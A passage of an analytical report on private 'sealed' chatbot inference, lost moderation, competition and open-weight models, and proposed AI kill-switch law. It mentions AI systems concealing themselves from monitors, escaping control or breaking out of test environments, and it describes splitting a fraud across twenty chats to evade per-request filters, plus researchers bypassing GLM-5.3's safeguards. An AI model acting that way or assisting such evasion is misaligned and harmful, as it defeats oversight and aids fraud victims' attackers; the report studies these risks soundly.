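4. The phone encrypts the question with a temporary key that it shares only with the trusted execution environment.
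5. The trusted execution environment decrypts the question, the model writes an answer, and the answer goes back to the phone in encrypted form.
6. The server erases the exchange from memory and writes nothing to disk.

The third step, remote attestation, proves which software is running, but not that it is trustworthy. Independent researchers have to establish that by inspecting the software in the log, and Meta has not yet given them all the access it promised, according to the legal scholar Barczentewicz in *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*.

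A temporary chat in ChatGPT feels much the same to the user as a chat in Meta's service, since neither is added to the user's history. But OpenAI receives the text in readable form and can keep it for up to 30 days, during which a court can demand it, whereas Meta never has a readable copy to hand over.

### Who else has built one

Apple introduced the same basic design in 2024 as Private Cloud Compute, for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, for some Pixel phone features. Both serve assistants built into a device. Confer, a chatbot from Signal's creator Moxie Marlinspike, is closer to a private version of ChatGPT. Marlinspike says that only users can read their chats (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*). Confer also lets people keep their chat history, encrypted with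 a key from their own devices, so a sealed service doesn't have to forget everything as Incognito Chat does.

*OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented its version, Private Inference, at a developer event on September 29. Sam Altman announced the first customer tests on November 25. The product is still at an early stage and has no public price, according to *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026). OpenAI may intend to go further. Its job advertisement *Software Engineer, Private Computing* describes a team that uses trusted execution environments and end-to-end encryption for features of ChatGPT, the API and future consumer devices.

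In October, ChatGPT users got Locked Chats, which hides chosen conversations behind a PIN and keeps them out of the user's history and search. Tronco (2026), in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN*, pointed out that the feature doesn't change how OpenAI stores these conversations or whether it trains models on them. It protects a user from someone who picks up the phone but not from OpenAI or a court, so it isn't a sealed service, though it is easy to confuse with one.

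Anthropic has focused on letting business customers hold their own monitoring data, but its servers still process readable prompts. Marlinspike said in October that neither ChatGPT nor Claude was a private service, although he thought the large labs could build one.

### Which controls remain

Christakis and Swire sum up the effect of Meta's design as "cannot read, cannot moderate". They mean the usual form of moderation, in which software flags a conversation, a person reads it and the company may call the police. Some controls don't require anyone outside the sealed environment to read conversations.

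| Control | In Incognito Chat |
|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Work as usual, because they are part of the model |
| Automatic filters | Can block an answer, but can't tell anyone that they did |
| Limit to text | Prevents users from uploading or generating images |
| Account bans | Possible, but not for what someone typed in a sealed chat |
| Limits on the number of requests | Possible, because they don't depend on content |
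| Withdrawal of the service | Works as usual |
| Human review | Lost, unless the user reports the chat |
| Evidence for the police | Lost on Meta's side |
| Learning from missed cases | Mostly lost |
| Patterns across chats | Lost |

Experts disagree about how many filters Incognito Chat has. Christakis and Swire say that separate classifiers run beside the model and can refuse a request that the model would have answered. Barczentewicz reads Meta's public statements as describing only refusals by the model itself. Christakis and Swire take their list of filters from a Meta post about Llama 3, an older model, so the list is weak evidence about what runs today. All three agree that no filter's verdict is supposed to leave the sealed environment. Meta's technical paper also requires that outsiders be unable to guess a verdict from the amount of data a filter sends.

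Meta AI temporarily stops answering someone who repeatedly tries to get around its refusals, according to Christakis and Swire. If that block operates only inside the sealed environment, it probably ends with the chat, because the server keeps no record and can't recognize the same person next time. The phone app could enforce a longer block, but a determined user might alter the app.

Incognito Chat is limited to text, so nobody can upload or generate an image in it. This matters because the clearest loss of detection when Messenger adopted encryption was of child-abuse images. If Meta allows images later, a filter inside the system could compare them with the hashes of known abuse images and refuse to continue, but it couldn't report the user unless Meta also built a way to send information out.

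Meta can still ban a WhatsApp account that sends spam or that other people report, and it could presumably deny that account the credential for Incognito Chat. It cannot ban someone for a dangerous prompt, because it can't read the prompt or connect it to an account. In the usual sealed service, by contrast, the customer logs in, so the operator at least knows who is sending requests.

Users can choose to send a conversation to Meta for review. This should help when the chatbot gives dangerous advice to someone who didn't want it, such as a person asking about medication, but not when the user wanted the harmful help.

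Without transcripts, Meta also has trouble learning which harmful requests got past its filters. Christakis and Swire expect Meta to improve the model with public posts, licensed material, synthetic data and user reports, but they think unusual failures will be harder to spot. Meta can still study ordinary Meta AI chats, which it can read, and use what it learns to update the sealed version's filter for everyone at once. This approach works less well if people with something to hide prefer the sealed version, because the ordinary chats will then contain fewer of the tricks Meta needs to learn about.

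### A fraud in twenty chats

Suppose a man plans to defraud customers of a small bank and spreads the work over twenty chats. In one he asks how banks word letters about suspicious payments. In others he asks for a friendlier draft, a web page with a login form, a telephone script for calming a worried customer, and help sorting a list of names by age. An employee of the bank could plausibly have written any one of the chats.

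If a filter mistakenly flags 1% of ordinary chats, and flags 2% of this man's chats because some of his requests are slightly odd, the chance that it flags at least one of his twenty chats is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. For an innocent person with twenty chats, the chance is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If one user in 10,000 is planning such a fraud, the filter will flag about 33 fraudsters and 182,000 innocent people among a million users.

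These flags are almost useless for finding him. In an ordinary service, the company could use them to decide where to look next, and someone who read all twenty chats would notice that the letter, the login page and the telephone script belonged together. In Incognito Chat, a flag can only block one answer, and he can then reword the request and continue.

| Service | What can examine all twenty chats together | Likely outcome |
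|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted service | Software and reviewers, while the logs last | A possible ban and police referral |
| No data retention, single-request filters only | Nothing at the provider | Usually no refusal, occasionally one |
| No data retention, with automated checks across requests | Software, using records the customer controls | A possible alert and account ban |
| Incognito Chat | Nothing | Usually no refusal, occasionally one |
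| Self-hosted model | Nothing | No outside check, and he can remove the model's refusals |

The man would face a tougher check if he did everything in one long chat, because the model and any filters running alongside it could then assess each request together with the earlier ones. Splitting the project across chats avoids this but takes some effort, because Incognito Chat carries nothing over between conversations and he has to paste in whatever the next step needs. A long pasted passage may also reveal more of the plan.

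A sealed service that remembered past chats would be more convenient for him but could also be harder to abuse. If the provider stored old chats in a form that only the trusted execution environment could open, filters there could compare all twenty without any employee reading them. Christakis and Swire mention confidential memory as an open question about how useful Incognito Chat is. Such memory could matter as much for safety, though it would create a lasting record that a hardware flaw might expose.

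### Alerts that leave the text behind

OpenAI has built a related system, Private Safety Processing, for businesses that don't want it to keep their prompts. Software looks for patterns across related requests and sends OpenAI only an alert, while the prompts stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI can use the alert to decide whether to act against an account, and the customer can examine its own records and share some of them to appeal. OpenAI is also developing an option to store the prompts itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. It began rolling the system out on September 22, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide by the consultancy Convective.

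Software can't detect behavior over time unless a record exists somewhere, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research observed in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). In his view, a promise of zero retention moves the work of investigating from the provider to the customer. He thought the technique was sound, since security companies have used indirect signals for a generation, but that it would be hard to verify whether an alert was right.

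Anthropic's planned system keeps monitoring data in the customer's cloud account and lets the customer control the encryption keys, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Eight members of a security group for large financial institutions helped decide what the software may examine and when a person may look. 凤凰网 reported that Anthropic won't charge for the system, but customers will pay their cloud company for storage and data traffic.

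These designs suit a bank, where the employee who misuses the model and the security staff who get the warning are different people. They work much less well for the twenty-chat fraud if the fraudster owns the business that bought the service, because an alert to the customer would warn the suspect. OpenAI would still get its own alert and could close the account, but it couldn't read the chats to check for a mistake, and the owner would be unlikely to share them. People who use a chatbot at home nearly always present the same problem, because they have no security department to receive the alert.

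Tetali, who works at OpenAI, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that confidential computing and attestation can improve both safety and privacy. Only part of this argument applies to consumers. A bank that refuses to let anyone store its prompts may accept automated alerts, which would give OpenAI a check across requests that it didn't have before. When a consumer moves from ordinary ChatGPT to a sealed chat, OpenAI loses human review and gains no comparable check.

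### What a company can be blamed for

A provider that can't read conversations has little actual knowledge of what its users are planning. Christakis and Swire consider this an important legal consequence of Meta's design and call it "no knowledge, no liability". Recent lawsuits over chatbots, including those that families of the Tumbler Ridge victims filed in April, depend largely on what the company knew or should have known. A provider that looks more carefully for danger therefore creates more evidence for anyone who later sues it.

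Incognito Chat leaves Meta with almost no such evidence beyond the fact that someone made a request. Plaintiffs could still argue that Meta should have known its product was dangerous and built it differently. Christakis and Swire therefore expect disputes to shift from how a company handled one conversation to how it designed its filters and refusals. A claim about design would be harder to prove if the user hadn't saved a copy of the conversation, because nobody else would have one.

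If they are right, lawsuits could have the opposite of their intended effect. OpenAI can respond to the Tumbler Ridge cases by reviewing more chats and calling the police sooner, or by making sure it never sees such chats. The second is cheaper and protects users' privacy, but it leaves potential victims less protected. Courts could prevent this by treating building a sealed service without adequate filters as negligence, though so far this is a prediction about how judges will reason.

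The police may also object to losing chat records, as they have objected to encrypted messaging since the 1990s. Christakis and Swire describe two views of the new dispute. One is that it differs from the dispute over messaging because the provider's own model takes part in the conversation, so the company is producing text it cannot inspect. The other is that it raises the same question of whether catching a few criminals justifies keeping everyone's conversations readable. Swire has long argued that investigators have more evidence than ever from phone locations, cloud backups, facial recognition and other sources.

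That argument is stronger when the police already suspect someone, because they can look at that person's movements, purchases and contacts. In the Florida case, they did not know about the threat until OpenAI told them. A sealed chat that disappears could also leave less evidence on a seized phone than the FBI got from the Claude records it took from Heppner.

### The case for losing human review

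Barczentewicz thinks Meta was right to leave human reviewers out. People ask chatbots about symptoms, medication, money and legal trouble, and some may not ask if a stranger could read the question. Once a flagged conversation reaches a reviewer's queue, a court can demand it, a thief can steal it and an employee can misuse it. He argues that a refusal inside the sealed environment avoids these risks because the conversation never leaves it.

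Barczentewicz also considers a likely compromise: a filter inside the system that sends only the worst conversations to human reviewers. Users couldn't know in advance which of their words would trigger it, because an AI filter gives different results for different phrasing and changes with each update. It might flag someone who asks about an overdose out of worry along with someone who is planning one. Barczentewicz would accept such a filter only if regulators insisted on more than refusals, and he expects determined people to get around it.

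An alert that contains only a category and a severity level would partly answer this objection, since the user's words would stay private. But even a label such as "threat of violence" is sensitive if attached to a name. It could lead the police to search the person's phone, and OpenAI would have no text to help it correct a false alarm. To protect innocent people, a provider would need to set a high threshold for alerts and so would miss more real threats.

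Barczentewicz hopes that the law will reward sealed services, perhaps by giving conversations with AI some of the protection that a client has with a lawyer. He compares the provider to a lawyer who can't reveal what the client never told them. The comparison supports confidentiality but doesn't address danger, because the provider's model does receive the user's words and may help carry out a harmful plan. A lawyer who heard a client plan a murder could at least refuse to continue and, in many places, warn someone.

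Marlinspike objects to monitoring more broadly. In his interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he said that AI companies score everything users do for "badness" and send the worst cases to human reviewers, and that this is becoming the largest surveillance system in history. He would have the companies monitor their models instead, by training small models that each recognize one kind of bad behavior and using them to check the general model.

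Monitoring only the model's behavior could catch a model that lies or breaks out of its test environment, and these checks could run in a sealed service. They would do less about the man with twenty chats. The model behaves properly in each chat, since drafting a polite bank letter is reasonable. The harm comes from how he combines the answers, so the checks may find nothing wrong.

### Can users trust the hardware?

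Meta hired security firms to look for weaknesses in WhatsApp's Private Inference system before relying on it. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several flaws that broke WhatsApp's privacy promises, all of which Meta has fixed. Christakis and Swire count 28 issues in that audit, eight of them serious. One flaw let software that manages the server supply a false description of the machine's hardware and use it to read protected memory. Attestation didn't catch this because it checks only the inputs its designers chose to measure.

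A second firm, NCC Group, spent 115 working days on the message-summary feature and confirmed from the source code that the feature stored nothing. The firm also noted that the user's anonymity depends on Meta and Fastly not combining the data each can see. Both reviews covered the underlying system before Meta opened it to full conversations, so they are only indirect evidence about Incognito Chat.

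Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), of the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, remain unconvinced that trusted execution environments (TEEs) solve the problem. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, they worry more about AI features that send messages to a company's server than about those that run entirely on a phone. *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?*, from Tech Policy Press, likewise found that TEEs can't provide the strict confidentiality of end-to-end encryption.

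Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the hardware separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. Users have to trust AMD and Nvidia instead of Meta's administrators. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that researchers are still finding new processor flaws years after the first famous ones, and that users can't fully verify any of these services. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* argues that the biggest problem is that outsiders have no good way to check whether a chip matches its maker's description.

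Physical attacks are a particular concern because the sealed computer sits in the building of the company it is supposed to keep out. The TEE.fail attack breaks this kind of protection with a device inserted between a processor and its memory. Meta says it guards its data centers and encrypts the server's main memory. The relay also makes it hard to steer a chosen person's chats to a compromised machine, so an attacker might have to tamper with many machines to read that person's chats.

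GPUs also have weaknesses. According to Barczentewicz, Meta acknowledges that neither its GPUs' memory nor the direct connections between them are encrypted, although Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes everything on Nvidia's H100 chip as encrypted and isolated in confidential mode. Barczentewicz accepts these risks because exploiting them takes a sophisticated attack, whereas anyone with a court order or the right password can get an ordinary service's logs.

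### Computing on data that stays encrypted

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the chip. A server calculates with encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result that only the user can decrypt. In a toy version, a user hides 5 by adding a secret 100 and hides 7 by adding a secret 200. The server, which never receives the 5 or the 7, adds 105 and 207 to get 312, and the user subtracts 300 to get 12. Real schemes are much harder to break and can also multiply, which a language model needs to do billions of times for each word.

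This makes the method very slow. A New York University newsletter, *AI Assistants*, judged it far from practical for AI models. In *THOR* (2024), Moon and colleagues needed ten minutes on one GPU to run BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million parameters, on 128 encrypted tokens. The strongest open-weight models have thousands of times as many parameters. Even if the method were a hundred times faster, this small model would need six seconds to process a paragraph. Apple already uses homomorphic encryption for simpler jobs, such as recognizing a landmark in a photo.

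If the method became fast enough for chatbots, it would give privacy a firmer basis but wouldn't restore any of the lost controls. The provider could run a safety filter on the encrypted prompt, but only the user could read the result.

### What sealing costs the provider

Confidential hardware adds little delay by comparison. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu et al., 2024) found that it slowed most typical requests to a language model by less than 7%. The slowdown was close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Most of the delay comes from encrypting data as it moves between the processor and the GPU, and a larger model spends more of its time computing inside the GPU. The result is less certain for the biggest models, which run on many GPUs that have to exchange data.

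A slowdown of this size can't explain why the leading chatbots don't offer consumers a sealed mode. Sealing has bigger drawbacks for providers. Meta can't use Incognito Chat conversations to train future models or choose advertisements, so Barczentewicz expects resistance inside the company. Users lose the memory that makes a chatbot more helpful over time, so some will prefer the ordinary version even if the private one costs nothing extra. OpenAI and Anthropic sell subscriptions and would give up less advertising income than Meta, so sealing may be easier for them if customers start to ask for it.

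## When does competition wear down safety controls?

Competition does the most damage to safety controls when the people a provider most needs to monitor can get what they want from a model that nobody monitors. The provider may hardly notice them leaving, because they are a tiny share of its customers. Losing a third of its customers to cheaper models might have little effect on safety if those customers only wanted help with spreadsheets.

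### What a user weighs

Suppose a user can choose between a controlled service, such as ChatGPT, and an uncontrolled alternative, such as an open-weight model on their own computer. If we measure everything in dollars a month, the user stays with the controlled service as long as

Q₁ − P₁ − B > Q₂ − P₂

Q₁ and Q₂ are what the two models' answers are worth to this user. P₁ and P₂ are the prices, which for a model at home include hardware, electricity and the user's time. B is the burden of the controls: refused requests, lost privacy and the risk of a ban or a police referral. Here are invented figures for two users:

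| | Accountant | Fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the controlled service (Q₁) | $60 | $60 |
| Its price (P₁) | $20 | $20 |
| Burden of its controls (B) | $2 | $25 |
| **Net benefit of staying** | **$38** | **$15** |
| Value of the uncontrolled model (Q₂) | $40 | $40 |
| Its price (P₂) | $5 | $5 |
| **Net benefit of leaving** | **$35** | **$35** |

The accountant stays and the fraudster leaves. If the fraudster's victims lose $5,000 a month, neither column includes that loss. The provider's accounts don't include it either unless someone sues, because the provider loses the same $20 whichever customer leaves.

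The controlled service is worth $20 more to the accountant than the uncontrolled model and costs $15 more, so the accountant will put up with a burden of at most $5. If the uncontrolled model improves until it is worth $44, the limit falls to $1 and the accountant leaves too. A provider with a large lead in quality can therefore keep strict controls, while one with a small lead has to loosen them, cut its price or lose customers.

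How far closed models lead open ones depends on the task. Mozilla found that the best open and closed models could both complete software tasks that take a person less than eight hours, but only the closed ones could complete tasks of 8 to 12 hours. For someone with short tasks, the difference in quality is close to zero, so the choice depends on price and burden. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up.

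Switching models also takes work, which the formula leaves out. A company that has written prompts, safeguards and automated workflows around one model may have to adapt them all for another, according to *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025). Users may also lose their chat history and the personalization built on it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that moving more work to open models would have been worth about $25 billion a year. Customers passed up that gain, presumably because they valued reliability or wanted to avoid the trouble of switching. A criminal starting a new scam has no existing workflow to adapt, so these obstacles probably deter ordinary customers from switching more than they deter harmful ones.

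### Who leaves

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,000 intend harm. An uncontrolled model then draws away 5% of the ordinary users (49,950) and 60% of those who intend harm (600). The provider keeps about 95% of its customers, but its controls no longer reach most of the people they were meant to stop. The first row of this table shows this case, and the other rows vary the invented figures.

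| Ordinary users who leave | Harmful users who leave | Customers the provider keeps | Harmful users still under its controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 95% | 400 |
| 1% | 90% | 99% | 100 |
| 30% | 30% | 70% | 700 |
| 30% | 5% | 70% | 950 |

The second provider has kept almost all of its business but lost nearly all of its influence over misuse. The last provider's controls still cover almost everyone they were meant for, even though it has lost a lot of business. This could happen if ordinary customers leave to save money while criminals stay because they need the strongest model for difficult work.

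In the first case, the provider could report less misuse after the customers left, because harmful users would fall from one in 1,000 of its customers to about one in 2,400. One in 84 of the people who left would be harmful users, but nobody would be counting them.

A user's departure adds to harm only if the provider's controls would have stopped that user and the other model is good enough for the job. If the controls would have stopped half of the 600, and 40% of those can do the same harm with the other model, the departures add 120 harmful projects. If the controls would have stopped only 5%, the departures add 12. How much harm competition adds therefore depends partly on how well the controls work, which providers haven't measured.

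Even a low departure rate matters for the worst harms. Suppose five of the 1,000 could build a biological weapon with a model's help. If each has a 5% chance of leaving, there is a 23% chance that at least one does, and if each has a 60% chance, it is almost certain that at least one does.

Losing many ordinary customers can matter too, because some people become dangerous without having planned to avoid detection. The man in Florida who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend doesn't seem to have thought about monitoring when he chose it. People like him will leave for the same reasons as everyone else, so a provider that loses 30% of its users to cheaper models may lose roughly 30% of warnings like his.

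Nobody has measured the real departure rates, but harmful users have good reason to leave. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, so someone who wants that kind of help doesn't need an altered copy. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects criminals to use private models to run teams of hacking agents through each stage of a break-in.

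Running a model of that size takes skill and expensive hardware. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore concludes that the risk from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. Attackers with fewer resources can rent the same model from a host, which may or may not monitor them.

Some people who leave a provider because of its safety controls are doing useful work. *when guardrails go wrong* argues that open models make it easier to defend computers, and a security researcher who switches to one after repeated refusals may find more flaws. A full account would subtract that benefit from the added harm.

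### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the capability gap between open-weight and closed models in days. It takes an open-weight model's score on a broad index and finds the first day that a publicly available closed model had reached it. On December 3, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

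The gap measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. Most other major releases since 2024 were also two to six months behind at launch (DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind), so the gap hasn't been shrinking steadily.

Open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cybersecurity in October, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after that measurement, so the gap may be smaller now.

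Governments have also measured how far open-weight models lag. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two earlier models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found them four to seven months behind the frontier on cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 matched a six-month-old closed model overall and a four-month-old one on cybersecurity. Open-weight models therefore don't always lag further behind in hacking than in other skills.

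These figures could make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 tests, found that they trail closed models by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train for. The gap is also longer for people who want strong AI on a home computer, where no company can take it away. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the best closed models within a year.

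### What a provider can do with a few months

While the gap lasts, anyone who wants the newest abilities has to accept the provider's controls. The provider can give a new model first to people who protect computer systems, watch how attackers try to misuse it, and close the accounts of those it catches. The AI Security Institute describes the gap as time for these defenders to prepare.

Anthropic used its head start this way in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Less than five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks by itself. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in one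 test, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On that task, the head start was shorter than Epoch AI's broader index suggests.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the fix reaches their computer. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developer had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built attacks on six recent releases for about $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let an attacker read files on the victim's computer. Firefox updates itself, so its users are exposed only briefly. Owners of self-hosted servers often take months to update, which could use up defenders' whole head start.

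Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that restricting one closed model makes little sense when free ones are so close behind. This is right if the aim is to keep the ability from attackers permanently, but the 10,000 vulnerabilities show that even a temporary restriction can be worthwhile. A temporary restriction does much less against fraud or biological weapons, which no software update can stop.

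It isn't clear how much harm followed when the cybersecurity head start ended. Blanco reported that Nathan Lambert had observed that, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model. That counts against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and attacks are hard to trace to a self-hosted model.

### Customers who want more control

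Some customers prefer stricter controls. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child, for example, may want one that refuses sexual or violent requests. For such customers B is negative, and stricter controls help the provider attract them. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025, about a month after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company.

Businesses want control because they pay for an AI system's mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot offers a customer unqualified legal advice. In Tsoy's mathematical model, one provider sells AI to several firms. The provider chooses how much safety training to do and bargains with each firm over the price. The firms can then add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

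Each firm aims for a level of safety training equal to (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)). Here b reflects the cost of accidents, A is how strongly the firm's profit depends on its costs, λ is the price of safety training, and β is how quickly accidents fall as training increases. If β is 1, the formula becomes √(bA/λ), so a firm whose accidents cost four times as much wants twice as much safety training. Anything that makes accidents more expensive for the firm, such as lawsuits or lost customers, therefore raises its demand for safer AI.

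Tsoy found that competition among the firms generally pushes their own safety spending above the level that would maximize the industry's profit. The provider may still spend too little, because its safety work benefits every firm but it recovers only part of that benefit in fees. Tsoy's model has no rival provider or open-weight alternative, and it covers everyday mistakes rather than catastrophes.

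Customers most want safety controls that protect them. A bank will pay for a chatbot that doesn't insult its customers or delete its files. It has much less reason to pay for a system that checks whether its staff are planning a murder, and it may object to the records that system must store. So the same customers could want safer AI and still push Anthropic to soften its 30-day retention rule.

Insurers could strengthen demand for well-controlled models by charging less to companies that use them. In late 2025, several instead asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. A company without this cover has to pay for its AI system's mistakes itself, which gives it a reason to choose a careful provider or use less AI.

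A provider's reputation also matters to its investors. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the business risks in Anthropic's filing to go public included the company's dispute with the Pentagon, its chief executive's reputation and possible catastrophic harm from its own technology. The Pentagon dispute shows that a company can lose a large customer by limiting how its technology is used, even while the limit reassures others.

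### What economists expect from a safety race

A company with more to lose has to be more careful, which can help its rivals. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an established AI company and a newcomer that can operate with weaker safety. Each divides its training data between examples that make its AI more useful and examples that make it safer. The established company has to use more of its data for safety, so the newcomer can match its usefulness with less data overall.

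The advantage grows with the size of the established company. In a version of the model with settings based on language models, the data the newcomer needs first rises in proportion to the established company's. It then rises only as the 0.75th power, so when the established company has 16 times as much data, the newcomer needs only 8 times as much. Beyond a certain point, more data gives the established company no further protection. The newcomer needs far more data to compete if the two companies face nearly the same safety requirements.

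The result depends on the assumption that safety and usefulness conflict, and it comes from a much simpler statistical model than a chatbot. Still, it helps explain why a developer under less public scrutiny might catch up while spending less on safeguards. Jagadeesan and colleagues treat this mainly as good for competition, but for misuse it means that customers won't necessarily end up with the most careful company.

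Companies may hold back if they expect a disaster to hurt them too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the leading firm gets too far ahead of safety research, it creates a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When that risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome, and the firms can slow down without a government forcing them. At risk levels in between, they may either race or slow down.

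The model is about the speed of development, but its logic also suggests why competition weakens misuse controls. A fraud or a murder by one user doesn't end the provider's profits, let alone its rival's, so firms lack the shared fear that restrains them in the model. Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their models can do. Customers and competitors can't easily see how carefully a provider monitors misuse, so a company could cut back on monitoring without provoking an immediate response.

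*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development over safe development when they had fallen behind. Participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. Real companies may behave more cautiously because, unlike the participants, they have lawyers, regulators and their reputations to consider.

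### Providers that changed their controls

Z.ai tightened its controls before releasing GLM-5.3. In August it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security companies got access first. Z.ai also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, Baptista and Chen reported.

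Unlike Anthropic with Mythos, the company did not restrict access permanently. It argued that small security teams and developers of open-source software should have advanced defensive tools too. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the company's temporary limits with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models.

The safeguards that remained after the release were weak. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but their result is consistent with what other testers found for the previous version. Z.ai lost little business by delaying for two weeks, but that was also too short to give defenders much time.

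OpenAI, by contrast, made its specialized hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive in June. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the change came as Chinese models were catching up. The timing is consistent with competitive pressure, but OpenAI may also have wanted to help defenders, who had complained about refusals. Anthropic's retreat on data retention is a clearer case of customers getting a control loosened, because Anthropic designed the replacement with them.

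Companies are reluctant to be strict alone. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of invented dilemmas for testing AI models, includes one about two rival AI companies. If both enforce strict safeguards, they lose some risky but profitable customers and misuse falls sharply. If only one does, those customers move to its rival and the danger remains high, which is the worst result for the strict company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, saw similar reasoning in the filing, where Anthropic's support for slowing AI development depended on the rest of the industry joining in.

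A provider can also defend loosening a control by pointing out that a similar model is already available without that control. This argument relies on marginal risk, the risk that one release adds to what already exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes marginal risk as one way to assess open-weight models but warns that small increases can add up. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5% over the one before, the total rises by 63%, even though each developer could truthfully say that its own model added little.

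## Can law or other companies replace the provider's controls?

Governments and other companies can take over some of a provider's power to cut people off, but very little of its ability to notice misuse. An official can order a hosted model taken offline, a payment company can pressure a website that distributes harmful models, and a cloud company can stop serving a customer. None of them can see what someone types into a model running on their own computer, or recall weights that people have already downloaded, so their best chance to control an open-weight model comes before its release.

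### Who could switch off what, and when?

Several American politicians want an AI kill switch, a way to stop an AI system quickly in an emergency. Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed one for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have not made clear who would activate the switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

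The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House in July, is fairly specific on all three points. The secretary of homeland security would decide whether to issue an order, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. An order could cover any AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company sells hosted access to it and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The company would have to be able to stop the model from answering, suspend individual accounts and shut the whole system down. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

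The secretary could give such an order only after one of four kinds of incident. The first is unintended conduct by the AI system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The others are loss of control over the system, interference with a lawful shutdown, and concealment by the system from whatever monitors it.

This list mostly covers misbehavior by models rather than misuse by people. A terrorist attack planned with a chatbot would probably qualify only if it had already caused that much harm and officials counted the chatbot's help as conduct its developer had not intended. The bill also would not clearly have authorized the June order against Fable 5, because a way around a model's safeguards is not one of the listed incidents.

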